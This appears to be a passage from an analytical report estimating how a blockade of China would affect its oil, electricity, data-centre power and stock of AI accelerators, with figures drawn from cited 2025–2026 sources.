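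Together, all the measures except the new pipeline would provide about 1.2 million barrels a day after a year. If they start on Collins's timetable, the working stock would last about 230 days instead of 192 if rationing cuts oil use by 35%, and about 460 days instead of 300 if it cuts use by 45%. Without rationing, the measures would add only a couple of days, because most would start too late.

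A new Russian pipeline could help more, since it could carry oil that now leaves Russia by ship from its Pacific coast. Collins bases his estimate of six months to build it partly on the Big Inch, a 2,000 km American pipeline built in 350 days during the Second World War. At the pace China has built its own crude pipelines in peacetime, 1,000 km would take 15 to 20 months. If the new line did open after six months, it would extend the 45% case from 460 days to about 870, but the 35% case only from 230 to about 250, so China would still need severe rationing.

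With all these measures working, China could sustain about half its normal oil consumption indefinitely. Cutting consumption that far would be very hard. Rationing and voluntary restraint reduced American petrol use on the roads by 32% between 1941 and 1944, and China would also have to cut its use of diesel, jet fuel and chemical feedstock.

China has electric trains and cars, which wartime America largely lacked. Collins estimates that every million battery cars reduce petrol demand by 15,000 to 20,000 barrels a day. Chinese factories made 2.03 million electric and plug-in hybrid vehicles in October 2026, two-thirds of their total vehicle output, according to etnet's *【聚焦數據】內地10月工業增加值同比增4.8%，遜預期* (2026). A year's production at that rate could save 360,000 to 490,000 barrels a day if every vehicle was fully electric, stayed in China and replaced a petrol car. The real saving would be smaller,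 especially if the war disrupted car factories. It would also be mostly petrol, while heavy lorries, tractors and excavators need diesel. Electric lorries would help more, because each replaces far more fuel than an electric car.

Ninety days into a blockade, China could probably still meet most essential needs with moderate rationing. To last a year without exhausting its working stock, it would need to cut oil consumption by more than 35% from the start. By three years the stock would hardly matter, and China would have to manage with roughly half its normal oil supply, plus whatever got through the blockade.

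### What happened when the Strait of Hormuz closed

China experienced a partial shortage of this kind in 2026, when Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz. Between 45% and 50% of China's crude imports had passed through the strait. China's seaborne crude imports fell from 11.5 million barrels a day in February to 6 million in June, according to International Energy Agency figures in EconoTimes' *China's Seaborne Crude Imports Fell About 5.5 Million Barrels a Day* (2026).

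Collins estimated in May that China was missing 4 to 5 million barrels a day and that refiners would have to cut output by about mid-July to protect their stocks. He was close on the size of the loss, since total imports were 3.9 million barrels a day lower in the second quarter than in the first. But he was wrong about the stocks, because his 60 to 90 days is how long the working stock would last if China lost all its imports, and it had lost less than half. The same oil would last 140 to 260 days at a shortfall of 4 to 5 million barrels a day, so it would have lasted until late September even if China hadn't reduced its oil use.

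China also used far less of its stock than that. *How China Is Managing Lower Oil Imports*, from Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy, compares the second quarter of 2026 with the same quarter of 2025. China went from adding 1.57 million barrels a day to storage to withdrawing about 0.36 million, which accounts for more than half of the fall in net imports. The rest came from refineries processing 1.6 million barrels a day less, a cut of about 11%. In June they processed 12.5 million barrels a day, the least since early 2020.

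Before stocks ran low, refiners had thus already made the cuts Collins expected. Beijing was reportedly reluctant to let them use stored oil early in the crisis, and it capped fuel prices, so they could not pass on the full cost of crude. Wholesale petrol and diesel prices still rose by around $40 a barrel by early April. Beijing also restricted fuel exports, which fell by about 60% from a year earlier. The Center's account mentions no general fuel rationing. The Center estimates from production and trade data that petrol demand fell 5% in the second quarter and diesel demand fell 13%, though weak construction explains some of the fall in diesel.

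The drawdown continued into the autumn but remained small. Russell (2026), in *China Taps Crude Inventories ... Again*, estimated monthly changes in stocks by adding imports to domestic output and subtracting what refineries processed. With his later figure for September, these estimates add up to a net withdrawal of about 73 million barrels since the start of May. Vortexa put the total since the war began at 147 million. Depending on the estimate, China had used between a twentieth and an eighth of its stock. By November its seaborne imports had recovered to about 11 million barrels a day, according to UA.News' *Asia imported a record 28.4 million barrels of oil per day* (2026).

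The Center found no meaningful decline in Chinese economic activity during the spring. This is good evidence that China can give up about a tenth of its refinery output without much damage, and that Beijing would start saving oil early. It is much weaker evidence about a wartime blockade, because China was still importing 8.1 million barrels a day that spring and a tight blockade would leave it about one million.

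### Who would get the fuel

The armed forces would almost certainly get fuel first. Farms and food lorries would probably come next, because Collins ranks the Communist Party's survival as Beijing's top priority and ties it to fuel and price stability at home. Other essential freight would follow. Private driving, flights and much construction would lose fuel early. Collins estimates that restricting civilian flights could save 200,000 to 250,000 barrels of jet fuel a day, and that moving a tenth of lorry freight to rail could save 200,000 to 300,000 barrels of diesel a day.

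Chemical plants might also lose oil to transport. During the Hormuz crisis Beijing shifted refiners from petrochemicals to transport fuels, according to the consultancy Energy Aspects' *The central bank of oil* (2026). WAM's *World oil demand forecast to fall by 2.7 mb/d in 2026* (2026), citing the International Energy Agency, reports that the war affected petrochemical feedstocks more than any other oil product worldwide. Plastics, resins and solvents are made from the same crude as diesel, so a government short of diesel would be tempted to make less of them. AI hardware needs such materials in cables, circuit boards and chip packages, but only in small quantities, so the state could probably protect the AI industry's share if it identified the right factories in time.

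Accelerators are small, so freight would be a minor problem for AI companies. Data centre construction would suffer more from a fuel shortage, because excavators and concrete mixers run on diesel, and steel and cement must travel in bulk. The shortage would therefore slow the growth of computing capacity before it affected the machines already running.

A deep cut in oil use could also hurt AI companies through the wider economy. If it closed factories and reduced household incomes, they would lose paying customers, and the government would have less tax revenue to support them. The milder shortage of 2026 did not have that effect on the technology industry. In October, refineries processed 8.1% less crude than a year earlier and steel output fell by 5.1%, but output of computers, communications equipment and other electronics rose by 19.4%.

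## Electricity for data centres

Losing imported oil would barely reduce China's electricity supply, because its power stations burn hardly any. China generated 10,575 terawatt-hours (TWh, each a billion kilowatt-hours) in 2025, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Statistical Communiqué of the People's Republic of China*. About 60% came from thermal plants. These burn mostly coal and a small amount of gas, according to Reuters' *Renewables push China's fossil-fuelled power into first annual drop in 10 years*.

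*中国能源与排放趋势* (2026), a briefing from the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air, puts coal at 55% of generation. The China Electricity Council, the power industry's association, puts the non-fossil share at 42.2%, according to Zhitong Finance's *China Telecommunication Union*. That leaves roughly 3% for gas. Hydro, nuclear, wind and solar plants produced 40.2%, so the other two points of the non-fossil share are presumably biomass and waste.

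| Source | Generation in 2025, TWh | Share | Fuel arriving by sea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | About 5,820 | 55% | Up to a tenth |
| Hydropower | 1,462 | 14% | None |
| Solar | 1,173 | 11% | None |
| Wind | 1,128 | 11% | None |
| Nuclear | 485 | 5% | Some uranium, but reactors refuel only every year or so |
| Gas | About 290 | 3% | About a fifth |
| Biomass and waste | About 220 | 2% | Little |

### What lost gas and coal would remove

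Gas generates 3% of China's electricity, and a blockade would cut off about a fifth of the country's gas supply. If power stations lost only their proportional share, total generation would fall by 0.6%. Beijing might instead keep the remaining gas for homes and factories, in which case the full 3% could be lost. Coal plants could replace even that, because they ran at only 48.2% of capacity in 2025, according to Wood Mackenzie figures in Petromindo's *China coal-fired power generation falls in 2025 as renewables outpace demand growth*. Replacing all gas-fired generation would raise that figure to about 51% and take roughly 120 million tonnes of coal a year, or 2.5% of China's annual coal output.

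Imported coal matters more than imported gas. According to Dabbar (2023), *Potential Energy Challenges from a China-Taiwan Conflict Scenario*, China imported 323 million tonnes of coal in 2021 and mined 4,126 million, so imports made up about 7% of the total. Imports have grown since, but some come overland from Mongolia and Russia, so a cautious guess is that a tenth of China's coal now arrives by ship. If power stations and other users lost the same proportion of their coal, electricity generation would fall by 5.5%. Including gas, about 6% to 8% of China's electricity depends on seaborne fuel.

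Chinese mines would have to produce about 11% more coal to replace imports. They raised output by more than that between early 2021 and early 2023, so a shortage in the first year could ease in the second. But coal mining uses a lot of natural gas, according to Dabbar, and the lorries in open-pit mines need diesel. Beijing would have good reason to supply the mines early, since so much else depends on them.

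Over three years, new wind and solar farms could replace much of the electricity lost to the blockade. Wind and solar output rose by about 465 TWh in 2025, or 4.4% of national generation, and two years of growth at that pace would add more than the blockade took away. Solar panels would be plentiful, because a blockade would keep most of China's surplus at home. In 2025 China made 833 gigawatts (GW) of solar cells, while its own solar capacity grew by about 314 GW. Building the farms would still take diesel and steel, and coal plants would have to meet demand on winter evenings.

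### How much data centres use

Computing consumed 1.6% of China's electricity in 2025, according to a Shanghai Securities News report cited in Dialogue Earth's *Computing power features in China's new-energy plan*. That is 166 TWh of the 10,368 TWh China used.

International estimates are somewhat lower. Data centres worldwide used 485 TWh in 2025, 17% more than the year before, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. China accounted for a quarter of the 2024 total, according to IEA findings reported in Carbon Brief's *How China is managing the rising energy demand from data centres*. That is about 104 TWh, or 1% of China's electricity consumption. Other estimates for China in 2025 range from 100 to 200 TWh, probably because they define data centres differently. Even the highest is under 2% of the country's consumption.

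AI accounts for only part of this, and its share has to be estimated from the power its chips draw. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates that the campus, in Inner Mongolia, holds only Huawei Ascend 910C chips, equivalent to 123,000 H100s (H100e), and that its computing equipment draws 221 megawatts (MW). That is 1.8 kilowatts per H100e. If cooling and other losses add a fifth, a million H100e of these chips running all year would use about 19 TWh, or 0.18% of China's electricity. China could therefore power several million H100e with 1% of its supply.

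Other users could easily give up that much. Mining, manufacturing, construction and utilities together used 6,637 TWh in 2025, according to *2025年全社会用电量首超10万亿千瓦时* (2026), a report in the statistics bureau's newspaper, 中国信息报. Cutting their use by 2.5% would free enough electricity for every data centre in the country. Cutting aluminium smelting alone would almost make up for a serious shortage. China made 45 million tonnes of aluminium in 2025, using roughly 13,500 kilowatt-hours a tonne, so cutting output by a little over a quarter would free as much electricity as all data centres use.

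The blockade would force some of these cuts anyway. Dabbar calculates that losing all seaborne oil and gas could reduce China's GDP by about 17%. The estimate is crude because it assumes that output falls in proportion to energy supply and that nobody saves fuel. If factories lost their materials or customers and industry used even 5% less electricity as a result, the saving would be twice what data centres consume. Some of the saved electricity would go to homes and vehicles that switched from gas and oil.

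Dialogue Earth reports a projection that computing will add more than 100 TWh of electricity demand a year from 2026 to 2030, which would take it to about 6% of China's consumption. The Standard's *A 5 second AI Video consumes 10 phone charges* reports that the energy regulator forecasts growth of roughly 600 TWh a year for the whole country. A war that cut the supply of chips would slow the growth in electricity needed to run them.

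### DeepSeek's planned site

DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DT chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to Bloomberg reporting summarised by TechNode (2026). It plans to use them for inference and has no current plans to train models on them. The roughly one-gigawatt site, in the city of Ulanqab, could partly open in late 2027 or early 2028, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*. CnTechPost's *DeepSeek plans Inner Mongolia data center ahead of new AI model launch* (2026) reports that DeepSeek has not confirmed the plan but has advertised jobs in the city, which has abundant power and a cool climate.

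A similar building nearby gives an estimate of the power the chips would need. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that a new hall at Huawei's own campus in Hohhot will hold about 76,000 Ascend 950DTs and add 135 MW of demand from computing equipment. That is about 1.8 kilowatts a chip, including its share of the server and network. The calculation for DeepSeek is then:

- Chips and servers: 160,000 × 1.8 kilowatts = about 285 MW.
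- Cooling and other losses, at a fifth of that: about 55 MW.
- Total: about 340 MW, or 3 TWh over a year at full load.

The allowance for cooling comes from BestHub's *Why DeepSeek Is Moving Its AI Heart to the Mongolian Grasslands*, which claims that new centres in Ulanqab use less than 1.2 times the power of their computing equipment. This source is weak, but a higher ratio would change little. At 1.5 times, the total would be about 430 MW.

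Inner Mongolia could easily supply this electricity. It was one of five provincial-level regions that each sent out over 100 TWh more than they took in during 2025, according to the state television report *我国新能源新增发电量占全社会新增用电量97.1%* (丁, 孙 and 杨, 2026). DeepSeek's chips would use no more than 3% of that surplus. Adding the VNET and Huawei campuses at their full projected size would bring the total to about 14 TWh, which is still under a seventh of the surplus.

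### The cost of less efficient chips

Chinese accelerators need more electricity than Nvidia's H100 for the same arithmetic. Nvidia rates an eight-chip H100 server at up to 10.2 kilowatts, or about 1.3 kilowatts per chip. By the estimates above, an Ascend 910C system needs about 40% more power than an H100 system for the same rated speed. An Ascend 950DT system needs nearly three times as much power as the H100 system, since each 950DT is about half as fast as an H100. Rated speed understates the 950DT's usefulness, because its faster, larger memory suits demanding inference, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. But Nvidia's newer chips are more efficient than the H100.

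The extra power that Huawei chips need hardly matters in Inner Mongolia. H100s with the same combined speed as DeepSeek's 160,000 Huawei chips would draw about 125 MW, so using Huawei chips adds some 215 MW, or 1.9 TWh a year. At an assumed 0.5 yuan per kilowatt-hour, electricity for the whole installation would cost about $220 million a year. That is modest compared with the cost of building and equipping it, which Epoch's costs for the Hohhot hall suggest would be over $10 billion.

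Inefficient chips need more transformers, cooling equipment and floor space for each unit of computing. During a blockade, construction would be short of diesel, so the extra building work could delay a new site even when the power to run it was available.

### Why the coast is more exposed

Most Chinese coal lies in the north, in Shanxi, Shaanxi and Inner Mongolia. Trains take much of it to ports such as Qinhuangdao on the Bohai Sea, and ships carry it down the coast to power stations around Shanghai and in Guangdong. A distant blockade would not affect this traffic, because the ships never pass through a foreign strait. A close blockade could stop it with submarines or mines, which is the most serious way a naval campaign could cause blackouts without striking land.

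Suppose coastal ships carry 500 million tonnes of coal a year, a round figure used for illustration. Moving it by rail would add almost a tenth to the 5.28 billion tonnes of freight that Chinese railways carried in 2025. Burning it near the mines would mean sending about 1,200 TWh of electricity south, more than the 998 TWh transmitted between China's grid regions that year. Railways and power lines could together replace the ships, but the shift would take time, and the coastal provinces would probably face heavy rationing in the first months.

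China's long-distance power lines have room to carry more electricity. The country has 24 ultra-high-voltage direct-current links and can send 340 GW from west to east, according to a People's Daily article summarised by Chinascope. Zhitong Finance reported that China's direct-current lines carried only 52% of their maximum in 2025. They have less spare capacity on hot summer evenings, when demand is high.

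The coastal city of Shanghai generated 52.2% of its electricity in 2025 and brought in the rest over transmission lines, according to 上海市经济和信息化委员会's *上海电力供应环境可持续性关键绩效指标报告* (2026), a report by the city's industry commission. Its demand peaked at 42.2 GW, and the most it ever drew from outside was 22 GW. If all its own plants stopped for lack of fuel on a day of peak demand, the lines could meet about half the demand. Even without a war, the China Electricity Council expected tight supply in summer 2026 in parts of eastern, central and south-western China, according to 廖's *中电联发布2026年电力供需预测报告* (2026).

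Since 2022, a national programme called "East Data, West Computing" has steered data centres away from the crowded coast towards inland hubs, including Inner Mongolia. Planners wanted cheap power and a use for western wind and solar energy, but the programme would also help in a blockade, because inland sites are close to their coal supply and do not rely on the long power lines to the coast. These sites suit training well because it does not require immediate responses to users.

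Companies could not quickly move their coastal chips inland once a war had begun. Lorries could carry the chips, but within 90 days only data halls that were already finished could house them. Epoch estimates that the first VNET buildings took about a year from land clearing to operation, and that Huawei's took about two years from the start of the building shell.

### Transformers and backup diesel

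China builds transformers on a very large scale. In 2025 it added 320 million kilovolt-amperes of transformer capacity at 220 kilovolts and above, about 5% of the capacity already in public substations, so ordinary breakdowns would not wear down the grid within three years. A few specialised parts could cause trouble, such as tap changers, which adjust voltage in the largest transformers and which China long bought from Europe.

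Data centres also keep diesel generators, which could cover brief power cuts but not weeks of rationing. Satellite images show generator enclosures at Huawei's Hohhot campus. The average Chinese customer lost power for six hours in 2025. If generators produce four kilowatt-hours per litre of diesel, covering six hours at every data centre in the country would take about 180,000 barrels a year. Running every data centre on diesel continuously would take over 700,000 barrels a day, when China under blockade might have only 5.2 million barrels of crude a day for all uses.

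Missiles or hackers could also disable the converter stations at the ends of the long transmission lines. The IEA notes that combatants have already targeted data centres in other conflicts.

### Who lost power in 2021 and 2022

China's recent shortages suggest how officials would ration electricity during a blockade. In September 2021 coal became so expensive relative to regulated electricity tariffs that many power stations lost money on every unit they generated and cut their output. About twenty provinces rationed power. Guangdong, Jiangsu and others ordered factories to close for several days a week or to work at night. Homes mostly kept their power, except in the north-east, where grid operators cut off whole neighbourhoods when supply suddenly dropped.

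Drought caused the second shortage. In August 2022 low rivers sharply reduced output from dams in Sichuan, which normally provide about four-fifths of the province's electricity. The provincial government closed most factories for more than a week to keep homes supplied. The order applied even to high-technology businesses, including makers of electronics, batteries and solar materials.

China ran short of electricity in 2021 despite having enough power stations, because price controls discouraged the stations from buying coal. Beijing also capped fuel prices during the Hormuz crisis, and it could repeat the mistake in a war. A data centre on the coast would then be at risk of power cuts unless the state put it on a protected list. The state could easily protect it, since a large site usually has its own grid connection.

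Power rationing like that of 2021 would slow training but not ruin it, because laboratories regularly save the state of a training run and can restart from the last copy. A site that had to shut down for two days a week would lose 29% of its computing time, so a run planned for 50 days would take 70.

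## Accelerators already in the country

In late 2026 mainland China probably held AI chips with a combined rated speed equal to about 2.5 million Nvidia H100s (2.5 million H100e). Nobody has counted them directly, so the estimate combines company accounts, criminal charges, press reports and some guesswork. The true figure could be as low as 1.5 million or as high as 4 million. Chinese laboratories would keep these chips under a blockade, but they would immediately lose the chips they rent abroad, and the chips at home would gradually break down.

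### Where the chips came from

Most of the figures below come from ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which counts China's chips source by source. The figures for smuggled chips come from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026).

| Source, to about the end of 2025 | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| Nvidia A800 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| Nvidia H800 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
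| Nvidia H20 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |
| AMD | 36,000 | 22,000 |
| Smuggled Nvidia chips | 466,000 | 660,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B and 910C | 1,250,000 | 701,000 |
| Other Chinese makers | 1,195,000 | 204,000 |
| Total | 4.9 million | 2.03 million |

American export rules explain the mix of Nvidia chips. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of chips that combined fast arithmetic with fast links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had roughly the arithmetic speed of the A100 and H100 but slower links. The United States banned exports of both a year later. Nvidia then sold China the H20, which has about 15% of the arithmetic speed of the H200, until the United States blocked those sales in April 2025. The H20 makes up almost a third of the chips in the table but 11% of their computing power.

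The 2026 additions are harder to count. Huawei shipped about 812,000 AI chips in 2025, according to IDC figures in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent*. If it shipped as many in 2026, and they were about as fast as its earlier chips, they would add 270,000 to 620,000 H100e. A few tens of thousands of Nvidia H200s also entered the mainland legally. These additions would bring the total to between 2.3 and 2.7 million H100e, not counting any chips smuggled in 2026.

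Even the legal sales are uncertain. According to IDC, AMD shipped 160,000 chips to China in 2025 alone, more than four times ChinaTalk's total for all years. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies had just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, or roughly one million H100e out of about 20 million. This count excludes smuggled chips and those from smaller Chinese makers, and adding both brings it close to the table's total.

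### How Epoch AI estimated smuggling

Smuggled chips leave the legal supply chain outside China and then reach buyers inside the country. Epoch AI estimated smuggling separately at each of these two points.

To estimate smuggling from the supply side, Epoch AI collected criminal charges and news investigations from 2024 and 2025, which allege that about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e, went missing or left legal channels. Two cases account for almost nine-tenths of that computing power. American prosecutors charged employees of the server maker Supermicro with diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 when it inspected the company's sites. Epoch AI lowered the total to allow for false allegations and for chips that never reached China. It then raised the total to allow for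 undetected smuggling, assuming that police and journalists had found about a quarter of the trade. Its median estimate was 530,000 H100e.

To make an estimate from the buyers' end, Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sold. It assumed 38 to 150 sellers in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025, with most selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It then added an allowance for companies that arranged their own smuggling, which gave a median of 700,000. Combining the two estimates produced the 660,000 in the table, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

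The agreement between the two methods only modestly supports the result, because both rest on thin evidence. Epoch AI based the detection rate partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, and took much of the resale method from the think tank CNAS. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for banned chips on three Chinese marketplaces, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, but called the data patchy and probably unreliable.

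ChinaTalk estimates smuggled computing power at 452,000 H100e. The two estimates of the number of chips are closer, at 378,000 and 466,000. Epoch AI's estimate of computing power is higher mainly because Epoch AI assumes that about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, each worth about 2.5 H100s.

Researchers found numerical patterns in leading Chinese open-weight models that suggest they were trained on Blackwell chips, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. But the laboratories could have rented the chips abroad, so the patterns are weak evidence of smuggling.

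### Checking the total against what China uses

In a companion ChinaTalk article, also titled *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a second analyst estimated how many chips China's AI services and laboratories would need. He calculated that chatbots, business software, video generation, surveillance and other inference kept the equivalent of 237,000 H100s busy around the clock. Chips that serve customers spend part of the day idle or waiting, so he divided by a utilization rate of 55% to get 431,000.

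For training, he started from the 2.788 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for its V3 model, scaled that up to all of China's developers, and got 298 million H100e-hours a year. If training clusters run for four months a year at 80% use, that takes about 128,000 H100e. Inference and training together therefore need at least 558,000 H100e.

He then assumed that only 20% of the chips China has access to are working at any moment, which implies a total of 2.8 million. ChinaTalk's supply count, which includes rented chips, is also 2.8 million. The match is weak evidence because nobody has measured the true share, and the estimate would be 1.9 million at 30% and 5.6 million at 10%.

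It seems unlikely that four-fifths of the chips will be idle by late 2026. If they were, China could lose many of them with little effect. In the second analyst's middle scenario, inference grows fivefold during the year, and by his method the minimum would then rise to about 2.3 million H100e, nearly the country's entire stock. Prices also suggest a shortage. In late October, mainland sellers were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for an eight-chip H200 server, roughly triple the price a year earlier, according to Reuters reporting in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*.

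A Chinese official said in a speech that the country had 1.59 million petaflops of AI computing at the end of 2025, according to a reader's comment on ChinaTalk's supply count. That equals about 1.6 million H100e if he meant 16-bit arithmetic, or 0.8 million if he meant 8-bit, which is faster. Both figures are lower than the table's total, though the official count may leave out smuggled chips.

### The H200s in Hong Kong

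The largest addition to the mainland's stock could come from chips stored in Hong Kong. Two people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in storage there in November 2026. An H200 has more memory than an H100 and the same rated speed, so these chips would increase the mainland's computing power by about a quarter.

President Trump approved H200 sales to selected Chinese customers in December 2025. The conditions that followed in January included independent testing in the United States and a limit of half the quantity sold to American customers (Financial Express, 2026). According to the think tank IFP, Nvidia had built about 250,000 new H200s by early March, when it paused production to wait for Beijing's decision. Nvidia later resumed production.

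Beijing kept most of the Nvidia H200s out because it wanted companies to buy Chinese chips. Its planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, has to approve each purchase. By August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s on the mainland, and regulators were directing buyers to put most of the rest in Hong Kong, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*. Hong Kong could not run them all, because 600,000 chips need 750 MW at about 10 kilowatts per eight-chip server, and the city's data centres together have about 581 MW.

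On 17 November Nvidia announced, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping licensed H200-generation chips to China. It had sold China $2.4 billion of them in the previous quarter, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. At an assumed $25,000 to $30,000 each, that is 80,000 to 100,000 chips, far fewer than are in Hong Kong. So Nvidia or its partners probably still own most of the Hong Kong stock and could sell it elsewhere before any war.

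If the chips were still in Hong Kong when a war began, Beijing could probably take them with little difficulty, though this is an inference. Hong Kong is Chinese territory with a land border to the mainland, so a naval blockade would not stop the transfer. Even with each server on its own pallet and 25 pallets to a lorry, it would take only about 3,000 lorry loads. Beijing would also no longer need to keep the chips out to protect Chinese chipmakers, because a blockade would already shield them from foreign competition.

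Finding somewhere to run the chips would take longer. They would need about 900 MW, including cooling, and new data halls take a year or more to build. Companies could instead make room by removing older chips. Replacing Ascend 910Cs with H200s would provide about 40% more computing power for the same electricity. A fair guess is that China could have some of the Hong Kong chips running within 90 days and most of them within a year. Engineers might first want to check the chips for tampering, since the licence terms required testing in the United States.

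Another large order might arrive before a war. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards. The cards are less powerful than the H200 and comply with the export rules. They would mostly help to run models.

### Which chips could train a frontier model

Training a large model requires fast arithmetic. It also requires fast links between chips, because thousands of them work on the same model and must repeatedly combine their results. During inference, when a language model writes an answer, the chip spends much of its time fetching the model's weights from memory. The H20's arithmetic is much slower than the H100's, but its memory is fast, so ChinaTalk considers it arguably better at inference.

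The chips best suited to training are the Nvidia A100s, A800s and H800s, the smuggled chips, and the H200s on the mainland. Together they come to about 900,000 H100e, a little over a third of the stock. Most smuggled chips are H100s or newer, so they supply more than two-thirds of this group's computing power and about a quarter of the total.

Huawei's Ascend chips can also train models, but developers have had trouble with them. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascends and failed, according to Tom's Hardware. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* examined the documentation of the 4,000 most-downloaded models on its platform in May 2026 and found that Z.ai was the only notable laboratory to disclose training on Ascends. Others may have done so without disclosing it. Epoch AI's 2025 article *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on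 compute* gives as its main reasons to doubt that Chinese chips could support the largest training runs that they have defects and are scattered among many developers.

Smuggled chips are also less useful when they are scattered. An H100 can send about 450 gigabytes a second to other chips in the same server, but usually only about 50 to chips in other servers. Links between cities are far slower. Ten thousand chips in one building can therefore train a model that would take too long to train if the same chips were spread across fifty offices. One seller told The New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time from him, while another described an order of 2,000. The schemes in the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases could have supplied much bigger clusters, but investigators have not published a list of where the chips ended up.

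If half of the 900,000 H100e are in clusters of several thousand chips or more, China would begin the war with about 450,000 H100e ready for large training runs. That share is a guess. Scattered chips would still be useful in post-training, because small groups of them can generate a model's practice attempts separately and send only the results to a central cluster. Companies could also bring scattered servers together by lorry, though they would need switches and cables to connect them.

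### Computing power rented abroad

Chinese companies also use many chips located abroad. Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). In December 2025, Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese provider $1.2 billion to use 15,000 Blackwell chips, equivalent to about 37,500 H100e. The Carnegie Endowment reports that many Chinese customers have signed contracts for five to seven years. Those contracts would do little to protect their access to the chips if the United States and its allies were at war with China.

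King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, sets wide limits on the amount rented. She starts with the roughly 20 million H100e sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025. Removing sales to China and to companies that don't rent out chips leaves about 16 million. Further deductions, mainly for computing power used by leading American laboratories, leave about 9 million available to rent, which is the most Chinese companies could be using. Deals reported in the press add up to about 670,000, and King thinks the true figure is probably close to that. ChinaTalk estimates about one million, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million.

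Losing 670,000 to one million H100e would remove 20% to 30% of the computing power available to Chinese companies. The damage to training would be greater, because many of the rented chips are Blackwells in large clusters. These chips are probably suitable for large training runs despite the delay in sending data between China and Southeast Asia, because the heavy traffic in training passes between chips inside one building. ChinaTalk argues in its supply count that the delay makes them unsuitable, but Carnegie's account of Alibaba and ByteDance contradicts this. Chinese rules on sending user data abroad are probably a bigger obstacle than the delay, as one of ChinaTalk's readers pointed out.

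All these estimates date from the spring of 2026. The American licensing rule of November 2026 may remove much of this computing power before any war begins. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China". If the rule works, a war would cut off less computing power, and the laboratories would already have had time to adjust.

### How the stock would wear out

Chips in a busy data centre fail often enough to matter over three years. Meta published one of the few detailed records, covering 54 days of training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s. Faulty chips caused 148 unexpected interruptions, and faults in their high-bandwidth memory caused another 72. At that rate, about 9% of chips would have such a fault in a year. A restart or a simple repair fixes some of these faults. If technicians could put two-thirds of the faulty chips back into use, the permanent loss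 would be 3% a year.

The share of chips still working after t years is (1 − f)ᵗ, where f is the share permanently lost each year.

| Time since the war began | 3% lost a year | 9% lost a year |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 99% | 98% |
| One year | 97% | 91% |
| Three years | 91% | 75% |

An initial stock of 2.5 million H100e would fall to about 2.3 million after three years at the lower rate and 1.9 million at the higher one. The loss at the higher rate would be about as much computing power as the Hong Kong stock could add.

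Actual losses could be lower than this range, because Meta's chips were fairly new and new hardware often fails more than hardware that has already run for a year. They could also be higher, because China's oldest A100s date from 2020 and smugglers may have handled some chips roughly. Operators can make chips last longer by running them cooler and below full power, though this slows them somewhat.

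Chinese firms already repair Nvidia chips without Nvidia's help, because the company does not service smuggled ones. In July 2025 Reuters found about a dozen small firms in Shenzhen doing this work, one of which repaired up to 500 chips a month. If 9% of the 466,000 smuggled chips developed faults each year, seven firms with that capacity could handle them. Repairers can replace fans, power components and damaged connectors. A failed memory stack is much harder to replace because it is sealed in the same package as the logic die, so a chip with that fault would usually be stripped for parts.

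Technicians would also have to combine parts from broken servers. An H100 or H200 server normally holds eight chips. If a quarter of all chips had failed at random after three years, only about one server in ten would still have eight working chips. Technicians could restore most of the others by moving working chips out of some damaged servers, and the emptied servers would supply power units, cooling parts and circuit boards. China makes many of the optical parts that connect servers, but replacements for Nvidia's network switches would have to come from existing stocks or dismantled clusters.

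## New accelerators from Huawei, SMIC and Chinese memory makers

Repairs can slow the loss of computing power, but adding more requires new chips, and under a blockade most of those would have to come from Chinese factories. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascend accelerators in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, with a combined rated speed of 880,000 H100e. It estimates that Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips worth 23 million H100e. Measured by rated speed, Huawei's output would be less than 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% if Huawei's is at the top of Epoch AI's confidence range and Nvidia's is at the bottom.

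About 43% of Huawei's 2026 computing power is in chips with foreign memory. Chips that could rely on Chinese memory provide about 500,000 H100e, of which only 120,000 comes from chips with high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

### Logic dies from SMIC

SMIC, China's largest foundry (a company that makes chips that other firms design), manufactures the Ascend 950's two logic dies on 300-millimetre wafers. It is the only Chinese foundry that can mass-produce logic chips on a 7-nanometre process, according to The Standard's *Chinese chipmaker SMIC increases prices on strong AI demand* (2026).

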